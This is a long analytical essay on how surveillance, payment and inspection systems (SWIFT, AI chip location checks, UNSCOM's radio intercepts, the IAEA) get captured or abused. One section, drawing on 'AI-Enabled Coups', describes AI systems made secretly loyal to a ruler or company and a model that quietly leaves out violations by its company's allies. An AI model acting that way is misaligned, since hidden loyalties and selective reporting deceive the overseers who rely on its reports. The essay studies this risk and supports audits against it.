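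Selective accusation is harder to spot when the evidence is true. Suppose a state that controls how the monitoring data is interpreted sees a hundred violations and reports only the forty that its enemies committed. It has forged nothing, so each report holds up when checked, and nobody outside the system can see the other sixty violations.

The party that runs the monitoring can also exempt itself. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither position was unreasonable, but the American one would have left one party armed while inspectors examined everyone else. A party can also exempt itself secretly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a state that finds a way to disable the rules on a very large number of AI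 chips, then refuses to sign the update that would fix the flaw. The rules would still bind every other state.

Domestic opposition is a much easier target than the attackers for whom the system was built. Suppose a movement needs 500 members before it can challenge a government, and one discovered member is enough to expose it. If each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away, the movement reaches full size about 61 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 100, it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. A system that caught only one lone attacker in a hundred would be useless against civilization-destroying weapons, which might require it to miss only about one in a million. Yet the same system could wipe out nearly every organized opposition before it became dangerous. (Real movements can survive some arrests, and the evidence on whether surveillance keeps regimes in power is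 a separate matter.)

### Hubs in the world economy

An operator doesn't have to build its own sensors if the world's business already flows through a few places it controls. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary commerce creates such places. A new bank or website gains most by connecting to whatever is already well connected, so networks tend to form hubs even though nobody planned them. A challenger to an established hub has to persuade many users to leave at the same time, and a better product is often not enough.

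A government with authority over a network hub can read what passes through it, including dealings between foreigners who have never entered the country. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. The government can also shut others out of the hub or penalize their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it. Britain had some of this power before the First World War, when it dominated the world's telegraph cables and drew up plans to disrupt its enemies' trade. Germany responded by developing wireless communication.

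A country that closes its own big market to a target denies it only one customer, but a country that controls a hub can also cut the target off from third parties. To do this, the government needs both a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies to compel the hub's operators to comply.

The internet shows that a state can have the ability to monitor other countries without the ability to cut them off. Farrell and Newman report that about 300 cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic, and that a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. After the September 11 attacks, the US National Security Agency used this position to collect foreigners' communications on a vast scale, both from technology companies and from the network itself. Michael Hayden, who had directed the agency, called it "a home game for us". But the US government mostly didn't cut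 countries off, because it had few legal tools for making internet companies exclude anyone and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

### SWIFT

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) gave the United States and its allies both abilities. SWIFT carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments, but it does not move the money. In the early 1970s banks still sent these instructions by telegram and telex, and the bank now called Citibank was developing its own replacement. European banks and Citibank's American competitors didn't want to depend on a rival's system that could become a chokepoint, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

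About 500 firms in 22 countries were using SWIFT when it sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. European regulators decided in 1997 that it held a monopoly position and had to admit more users. The ruling was sensible competition policy, and it made the world more dependent on SWIFT.

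In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its data. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. It gave way after September 11, 2001, when the US Treasury issued subpoenas. SWIFT could not easily resist them because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury's access stayed secret until American newspapers revealed it in 2006. European politicians protested, but according to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved as long as the US shared what it found.

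SWIFT was later used to exclude Iranian banks. In January 2012 an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for a nuclear weapons program. A US Senate committee approved language threatening SWIFT with sanctions, and in March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, which its chief executive called an "extraordinary and unprecedented step". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Iran lost almost half its oil export revenue and 30 percent of its foreign trade. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, so the disconnection can't account for all of these losses. Still, Iran's negotiators made lifting sanctions a top priority, and reconnecting the banks was a key part of the 2015 nuclear deal.

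In 2012 the United States and the European Union acted together to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send payment instructions. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT again, this time against European wishes. SWIFT cut off key Iranian banks, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Europeans had as much legal authority over SWIFT as anyone, but they lacked an agency as powerful as the US Treasury's sanctions office.

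Countries that feared the same treatment built alternatives. After Western politicians talked of disconnecting Russia in 2014, its central bank created a messaging system called SPFS. According to the Carnegie Endowment, in 2021 SPFS carried a fifth of domestic transfers, worked only during office hours on weekdays and limited messages to 20 kilobytes. By January 2024, Re: Russia reports, it connected 557 organizations from 20 countries, about a twentieth of SWIFT's membership. China's more ambitious system, CIPS, opened in 2015. *Infrastructural Geoeconomics* explains that CIPS also clears and settles payments, so it can in principle handle a payment from start to finish.

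SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, was tested in 2022, when SWIFT disconnected several large Russian banks after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's exports held up at first. The economists Mesbah Sharaf and Abdelhalem Shahen, writing in Asia Times, attribute much of that strength to high oil prices, though many people took it as proof that the sanctions had failed. They see SPFS as a buffer that kept some payments moving but never came close to matching SWIFT's reach.

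Better evidence comes from the accounts that banks hold with one another abroad, which they need to pay in foreign currencies. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarizes research that tracked these accounts from 2021 to 2025. Among sanctioned banks that still reported any such account, the share with one in dollars fell from 87 percent before US sanctions to 28 percent afterwards, and the share with one in euros fell from 85 to 22 percent. Sanctioned banks also lost partner banks for yuan, China's currency. Those that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners.

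Banks in Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan that were not under sanctions also lost access. Their foreign partners withdrew because they feared future penalties or didn't want the cost of checking. This gives the operator a power that no formal rule describes, because when it names some offenders, frightened intermediaries also cut off others in the same country without being told to.

Such banks did turn to the yuan. In 2021 the yuan almost never offered Belarusian banks the shortest route to a foreign bank, but by 2025 it did so for about 20 percent of them, more than the dollar alone. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point. Targets can therefore build alternative routes, but so far nearly everyone else has kept using the established ones.

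Even payments that avoid the dollar depend on banks that Washington can threaten. China and Russia now settle most of their trade in their own currencies, but *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026) reports complaints from a senior Russian banker that intermediary banks often reject payments without explanation. Chinese banks worry about losing access to dollars. A larger alternative may be coming in mBridge, a digital-currency platform that has the support of five central banks, two in the Gulf (Saudi Arabia's and the United Arab Emirates') and three in East and Southeast Asia (China's, Hong Kong's and Thailand's). *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing a June Financial Times report, says that preparations for its commercial launch were well advanced and that its fees would be half those of standard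 systems. Small firms might join for the lower fees without thinking about sanctions, which is also how SWIFT grew.

Control of payments has given the United States great bargaining power. It helped push Iran to negotiate, and it made Russia's trade slower and more expensive. But it did not topple either government or stop the war in Ukraine.

### Chips that report where they are

AI chips could become a similar hub. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. The US government already uses American dominance in chip design to restrict exports, but it sees little of what happens after a sale. Gomes mentions one smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

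Location verification would fill part of this gap. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after *t* seconds can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. In optical fiber, where light travels about a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without stealing the key.

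One landmark gives the operator a circle on the map that contains the chip, and several landmarks narrow this to the area where their circles overlap. Knowing where a single chip is located is fairly harmless, but the locations of all of a country's chips would form a map of its main data centers, including any that its armed forces use, and these would be obvious targets in a war.

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering, and officials would study what other security features to add.

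Beijing reacted to the idea before any such law existed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' proposals and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking Nvidia chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, but it published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers would eventually find them. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that would show customers where their chips were but could not control the hardware.

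Nvidia may well have been telling the truth, but it had no easy way to prove it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that reviewers may miss a subtle weakness in a finished design, and mentions long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency planted one in an American standard for generating random numbers. China also had a commercial reason to complain, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The episode still resembles what happened with SWIFT after 2014, when the mere prospect of control gave the target a reason to leave. Farrell and Newman describe an earlier case, in which a US decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

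The chip supply chokepoint may weaken before the monitoring is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. Metering computation on the chip would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. China and others will be trying to make their own chips during those five and a half to eight years.

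### Does pure verification add any power?

The flexHEG proposal is meant to provide the benefits of such monitoring without the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if an agreement uses the devices only for verification and not for enforcement, they would add no "directly restrictive capability" and so wouldn't significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power. Users would always know what they were proving and could refuse. The devices would go on specialized AI chips, not phones, and states that want to spy on people already have easier ways to do it.

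The claim is correct about the device, since a processor that can only sign statements can't switch anything off, but it is doubtful that the government's power is limited in the same way. In the same paper, a verification agreement depends on the understanding that a state which fails to prove compliance will face retaliation by other means. A state is then about as free to refuse as a traveler is to refuse to show a passport at a border. If one country also controls the supply of chips, it can treat a missing proof as a reason to stop deliveries. SWIFT's records didn't block payments either, but they helped the Treasury decide whom to pursue.

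A verification device might also become a means of control. The paper describes an optional addition, an operating license, without which a chip stops working. Each chip's license would need a fresh cryptographic signature, and whoever issued the signatures could shut down any user at will. A region lock would be less selective, because it would stop any chip that couldn't show it was close enough to an approved landmark server. Both use much of the same equipment as verification, so a buyer would find it hard to tell whether a chip could only record its use or also block it. Ansari makes a similar point about existing hardware. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, memory use and power, and with some extra logic engineers could adapt them to enforce limits set by a license. In another design Ansari discusses, each chip would contain 10,000 tiny security blocks that count down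 a usage allowance. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

A verification-only agreement probably adds very little to the power of either of two similarly strong rivals who can each make their own chips. If one starts cheating and the other notices, the other can drop the limits on its own chips at once, because nothing in the hardware enforces them. With built-in rules, a cheater might escape the limits for months while everyone else's chips were still restricted. The argument is much weaker for a country that has to buy its chips from the state that checks them. How far shared control of the software could protect such a country depends on who has to sign the updates.

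### Staff who can't refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to run a system of control, and some of those people refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents that exposed the agency's internet surveillance, and the uproar led to new legal limits on it. Such refusals are rare and often come late. But because rulers can't know in advance who will refuse, they hold back some orders they would otherwise give.

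Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who study the transition to advanced AI at Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state or of an AI company could replace soldiers, officials and researchers with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone could also make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves before others deploy those systems, perhaps across a whole army. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could get more help with planning, hacking and weapons development than all its opponents combined.

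Monitoring is unusually easy to automate because most of the work is watching and sorting. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff to watch about 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million staff. If software did the sorting, about 17,000 officers could review every alarm from the High-tech Panopticon, under the assumptions made earlier. Whoever ran the system would then need the cooperation of less than one two-thousandth as many watchers, and 17,000 loyal people are far easier to find than 45 million. Some of this software already exists. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though only when nobody was trying to hide the training.

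Secret loyalties in AI models would make it hard to tell who controls the monitoring. An international agency might own the sensors and employ the judges but rely on one company's AI model to interpret the data. If that model didn't report violations by the company's allies, the agency would unknowingly be serving the company's interests.

Enforcement is harder to automate than monitoring. People still have to make arrests and guard prisons, because no machines in service can do this on a large scale. AI also doesn't have to obey whoever is in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to audit them for hidden loyalties. A well-built system might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would, but only if people other than the ruler have a say in how developers train it.

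### When the power is decisive

An operator's power is decisive when nobody else can resist or reverse what it does. Three conditions seem necessary. The operator needs exclusive access to the data, because rivals who see the same data can expose false accusations and notice when it breaks its own rules. It needs to control enforcement, because otherwise it must persuade others to act. And there must be no army, nuclear arsenal or other armed force outside its command that could make it stop.

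| System | Exclusive access | Control of enforcement | No independent force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International nuclear inspections | Partly; states have their own intelligence | No | No |
| SWIFT and dollar payments | Partly; Washington shares with allies | Largely | No |
| American internet surveillance | Largely | No | No |
| American control of AI chips | Not yet | Partly, through export bans | No |
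| North Korea's surveillance of its own people | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its borders |
| High-tech Panopticon with a single world operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, if states have disarmed |

Among existing systems, only those of closed police states come close to meeting all three conditions, and only over their own populations. North Korea's government still has to deal with foreign armies, foreign broadcasts and people who escape. No international system fully meets even two of the conditions. The American payment system comes closest, but nobody has tried to enforce a financial judgment against Moscow with troops, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons.

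However, the conditions affect one another. If only one state could track every missile submarine and mobile launcher, it might be able to destroy its rivals' deterrents or coerce those rivals into giving up their weapons. Good enough sensing could therefore remove the independent force that now keeps operators in check.

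## What happened to past international inspection bodies

No international inspectorate has ever used its position to dominate the states it inspected. The documented abuses were by powerful member states, which used an inspectorate's access for their own purposes. A state has captured an inspectorate if it controls what the inspectors see, what they conclude or who leads them. The clearest case was in Iraq in the 1990s, when American intelligence took over part of a UN inspection effort. Other inspectorates have a better record, but they have also had much less power to misuse.

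### An authority that would own the uranium

The most powerful inspectorate that any government has formally proposed was never created. In March 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who soon became head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent President Truman a plan for an international atomic authority. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would own and control all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment. Countries could do only "non-dangerous" work, under license from the authority.

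International ownership was supposed to make inspection easier. If no country may enrich uranium at all, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant doesn't have to work out what it is for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He told the delegates that no adequate defense against the bomb existed, so he was in effect planning for an offense-dominant world. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech, in which he proposed that the authority run every dangerous plant and send inspectors wherever they needed to go. Baruch thought the authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognize misuse, so it would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Once the United States had disarmed, only the authority's staff could lawfully have studied bombs.

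To guard against concentrated power, the plan would have spread the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have plants on theirs. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Because of that deadline, Baruch wanted punishment to be fast and certain. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself or an ally. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for violations of the atomic agreement, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had.

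For the Soviet Union, losing the veto meant submitting to a majority that usually sided with the United States. Soviet delegates later argued that the United States would dominate the authority through votes it could always count on. They had some evidence for this in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's vote of December 1946, which adopted the commission's report on the plan 10–0, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

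The other main dispute was whether disarmament or control would come first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have cut its arsenal in stages, each only after a further stage of international control was working. One of the authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits near the start. The Soviet Union demanded that the bomb be banned first, which would have required the United States to disarm on trust.

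Better terms might not have saved the plan. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland digital archive, collects Soviet documents suggesting that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet bomb project was already under way. Still, their objection to losing the veto is hard to answer, because someone has to control any agency strong enough to punish a great power.

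### How the United States used the inspections in Iraq

In 1991 the UN Security Council created an inspectorate with extraordinary powers, but only over Iraq, which had just been defeated in the Gulf War. The cease-fire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked everything except the nuclear program, which it left to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site, read any document and question anyone.

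UNSCOM accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, according to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (Amorim, 1999). It also exposed a biological weapons program that Iraq had concealed until 1995. Amorim's panel, most of whose members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programs was gone.

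But UNSCOM depended on governments from the start. They lent it most of its staff, paid those employees' salaries, and supplied its leads. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph.

Iraq was good at moving things before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began to investigate how. It found that the security forces hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening to those frequencies to find weapons would also learn how Iraq guarded its president.

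*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then headed UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, in backpacks according to TIME, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. Decoding took too long for UNSCOM to act on these messages, but it learned from them how Iraq hid material.

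At this stage the UN still ran the operation. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their own governments. Ritter said his team threw away anything that concerned Hussein's personal safety.

In March 1998 the United States took over. It replaced the portable scanners with automated "black boxes" that monitored frequencies of interest to the US National Security Agency (NSA) and relayed the signals by satellite to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. American officials said they wanted to protect inspectors, who would have been in danger if Iraq had caught them with the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get the intelligence for itself, which is compatible with the officials' explanation.

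UNSCOM lost control of the intercepted information. Washington allowed only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy to see the intercepts. The Israelis had returned complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones, and Washington kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilize Hussein's government. US officials said this material had been of little value and that they had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM could not check this independently, and at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at Fort Meade.

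The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed this equipment, and said UNSCOM had requested it. That March, the Washington Post reported a second operation, which was much worse if the report was right. According to the Post's story, as summarized in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (Springer, 1999), American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The interception had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it.

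The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than for the black boxes. The Post relied on unnamed officials and documents, and the White House would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation, but they would be expected to deny it whether or not it happened.

It is also unclear whether the inspections helped the United States choose bombing targets. The inspectors left on December 16, 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says that newspaper reports credited the intercepts with helping Washington choose its targets. Lynch, who wrote one of those reports, called the matter unclear. He noted that the strikes destroyed the headquarters of several organizations UNSCOM had been studying,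 and the home of the official in charge of both hiding weapons and protecting Hussein. The United States could have found a large headquarters without UNSCOM's help, but a private home might have been harder to find.

Iraq had stopped cooperating before the strikes, and it never let UNSCOM return. No UN weapons inspectors worked there for nearly four years. American intelligence had learned more about Hussein's security forces, but the scandal helped discredit the inspectors who were tracking his weapons.

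### New rules for the next inspectors

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, says the decision reflected allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy.

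The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC changed who employed the inspectors. Most would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the approval of UNMOVIC's chairman. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the inspections, so UNMOVIC did not need governments to cover its salaries.

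The plan also required governments to give intelligence only to the chairman or to a single office, whose head would assess it and share sensitive items only with the chairman and people the chairman named. UNMOVIC could ask the suppliers questions, but intelligence had to flow "one-way only". *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) links this rule directly to the allegations about UNSCOM. The inspectors kept their strong powers, including surprise visits and flights over Iraq in their own aircraft.

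These rules had only one real test, when UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. It made about 730 visits to 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programs, though it said many questions remained open. Its chairman, Hans Blix, asked for more time. The US government badly wanted a different finding, so UNMOVIC's conclusions seem to have been independent. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search afterwards found no stockpiles.

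UNMOVIC still depended on outside intelligence. One-way rules stop an inspectorate from passing secrets to governments, but governments can still choose which tips to send. Blix later said that such tips had led to finds at only three sites, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The rules also couldn't guarantee that nobody would hide another antenna in the equipment, although an inspectorate that employs its own technicians is harder to infiltrate.

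### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a more typical inspectorate in that countries accept its inspections by agreement. About 182 countries had these safeguards agreements in 2024 (UN Geneva, 2025). The agency had its own nuclear experts when the Iraq inspections began, whereas UNSCOM had to ask governments for nearly all its staff.

Even so, the IAEA needs intelligence from its members, because inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss secret ones. Before 1991, Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons program from them. In 1993, the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of sites that North Korea had concealed. In 2011, the agency drew on information from more than ten member states for a report on Iran's possible weapons work.

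The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the information that governments give it. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had supplied the documents. An agency with its own competent staff can therefore catch some false evidence, although it can't know what a government has left out.

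Members can also influence an agency through its leaders. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats reported that ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, had said he was on their side on every major strategic decision, including how to handle Iran. This is the diplomats' account of a private conversation, and it does not show that he changed any finding. But if a director general chooses senior staff with one government's wishes in mind, that government may not need to plant spies to influence the agency.

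The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement protects inspected states by forbidding the agency to pass information from inspections to other states, apart from what its governing board needs to oversee the work. A state can also reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the most experienced. Because of the confidentiality rule, other countries mostly have to trust the agency's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Zero-knowledge warhead inspection, which aims to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design, would leave an agency with fewer secrets to keep.

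Iran says the IAEA broke its promise of confidentiality. In June 2025, TASS relayed a report by Iran's Fars news agency that the IAEA had passed confidential Iranian letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars cited an Iranian intelligence source. It also said the IAEA had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iranian officials have since repeated the accusation against the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi.

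The documents Iran has published fall well short of proving this. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), they allegedly include records of Grossi's meetings with Israel's representative to the agency, and her request to meet him urgently in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA, not yet its head, and ambassadors often meet each other. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* found mainly the Israeli envoy's personal correspondence in the documents. Ynet is an Israeli outlet, but Iran has had good reason to publish any stronger evidence it holds.

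Assassins could also have found some of the scientists' names in public documents. A Security Council sanctions list published in 2007 named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, who was wounded in an attack in 2010 and killed by Israel in June 2025. The killings alone therefore aren't evidence that the agency leaked names, though it may still have leaked others.

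Iran's intelligence minister has also claimed that Israel spied on Grossi and his agency. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that the minister said the files contained photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family. If so, the IAEA was a victim of Israeli spying, which is different from secretly cooperating with Israel. Grossi has accused Iran of spying too, saying in June 2025 that the agency had conclusive evidence that Iranian authorities had collected and studied its confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

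Iran has better evidence for its complaint that confidential reports reach the press. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quotes a confidential report on the same day the IAEA circulated it to member states. Any of those governments could have leaked it, so the leak doesn't show that agency staff were at fault.

The timing of the June 2025 attack on Iran made its suspicions worse. Al Jazeera's *Iran hardens stance against IAEA and its chief* recounts that the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations on June 12, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States later joined the bombing. The board's member governments had voted 19 to 3 for the resolution, with 11 abstentions. No public evidence shows that the resolution caused the attack, which must have taken much longer to prepare. Iran nevertheless passed a law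 suspending its cooperation with the agency.

The inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Nobody outside Iran can say for certain what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, and it wants assurances that nobody will misuse information about its program.

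That fear would make sense even if every inspector were honest. An accurate report on where a country keeps its uranium is useful to anyone planning to bomb it, and the IAEA cannot prevent an attack or force a country to let inspectors back in.

### Two inspectorates that dominated nobody

Earthquake sensors avoid much of this problem because they can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometers away, but in 1963 they weren't yet good enough to replace on-site inspections. Inspectors could determine whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also spy. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

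The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The organization that monitors it, the CTBTO, plans a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are working. The stations record ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Every signatory can get the raw data and the CTBTO's analysis, and the countries themselves judge whether an event was a nuclear test. (The Open Skies Treaty used a similar principle for photographs from observation flights.) If the CTBTO misreported a signal to please a powerful member, seismologists elsewhere could point this out.

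The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though North Korea never signed the treaty. But countries operate the stations on their own territory and can turn them off. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped sending data for a time. The treaty also allows on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force, which it still hasn't done.

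The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into countries. Since 1997 it has overseen the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. The OPCW's inspections have not given any country power over the others.

Powerful countries have still tried to influence or hack the OPCW. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 percent of its budget, led a campaign that removed the first director general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. Washington accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. An international labor tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence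 officers next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network.

The OPCW can also fail without anyone capturing it. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over most of its declared weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has.

### Why some were easier to capture

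| Inspectorate | Could a state lawfully refuse inspection? | Who could see the raw data? | Who employed the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | No | UNSCOM and a few governments; from 1998 the United States controlled the radio intercepts | Mostly governments |
| UNMOVIC | No | UN staff who needed it | Mostly the UN |
| IAEA | Yes, by leaving the treaty that requires it | Mostly agency staff | Mostly the agency |
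| OPCW | Yes, by leaving the treaty | Mostly OPCW staff; members can see one another's declarations | The OPCW |
| CTBTO | Not applicable yet; a state can switch off its own stations | All signatories | The CTBTO and the host countries |

A narrow mandate helps only if the instruments also collect a narrow range of information. UNSCOM was legally limited to investigating banned weapons, but a radio scanner picks up whatever people say on a frequency, including how they protect their president. The CTBTO can share its data with all its members largely because the data are fairly harmless. Seismometer readings, for example, are of little use for planning a coup. If the CTBTO tracked missile launchers, sharing the raw data would give every member a list of targets.

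None of these inspectorates had armed forces, so none could conquer a country or jail its critics. But member states with air forces still attacked Iraq and Iran. Denying an inspectorate weapons limits what its director can do, but it does little to limit what the most powerful government with access to its findings can do.

Because inspections depend on consent, a country can punish abuse by leaving or refusing to cooperate. This gives inspectors a good reason to be careful with its secrets, but it also lets cheaters escape inspection. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few days later, and tested a bomb in 2006.

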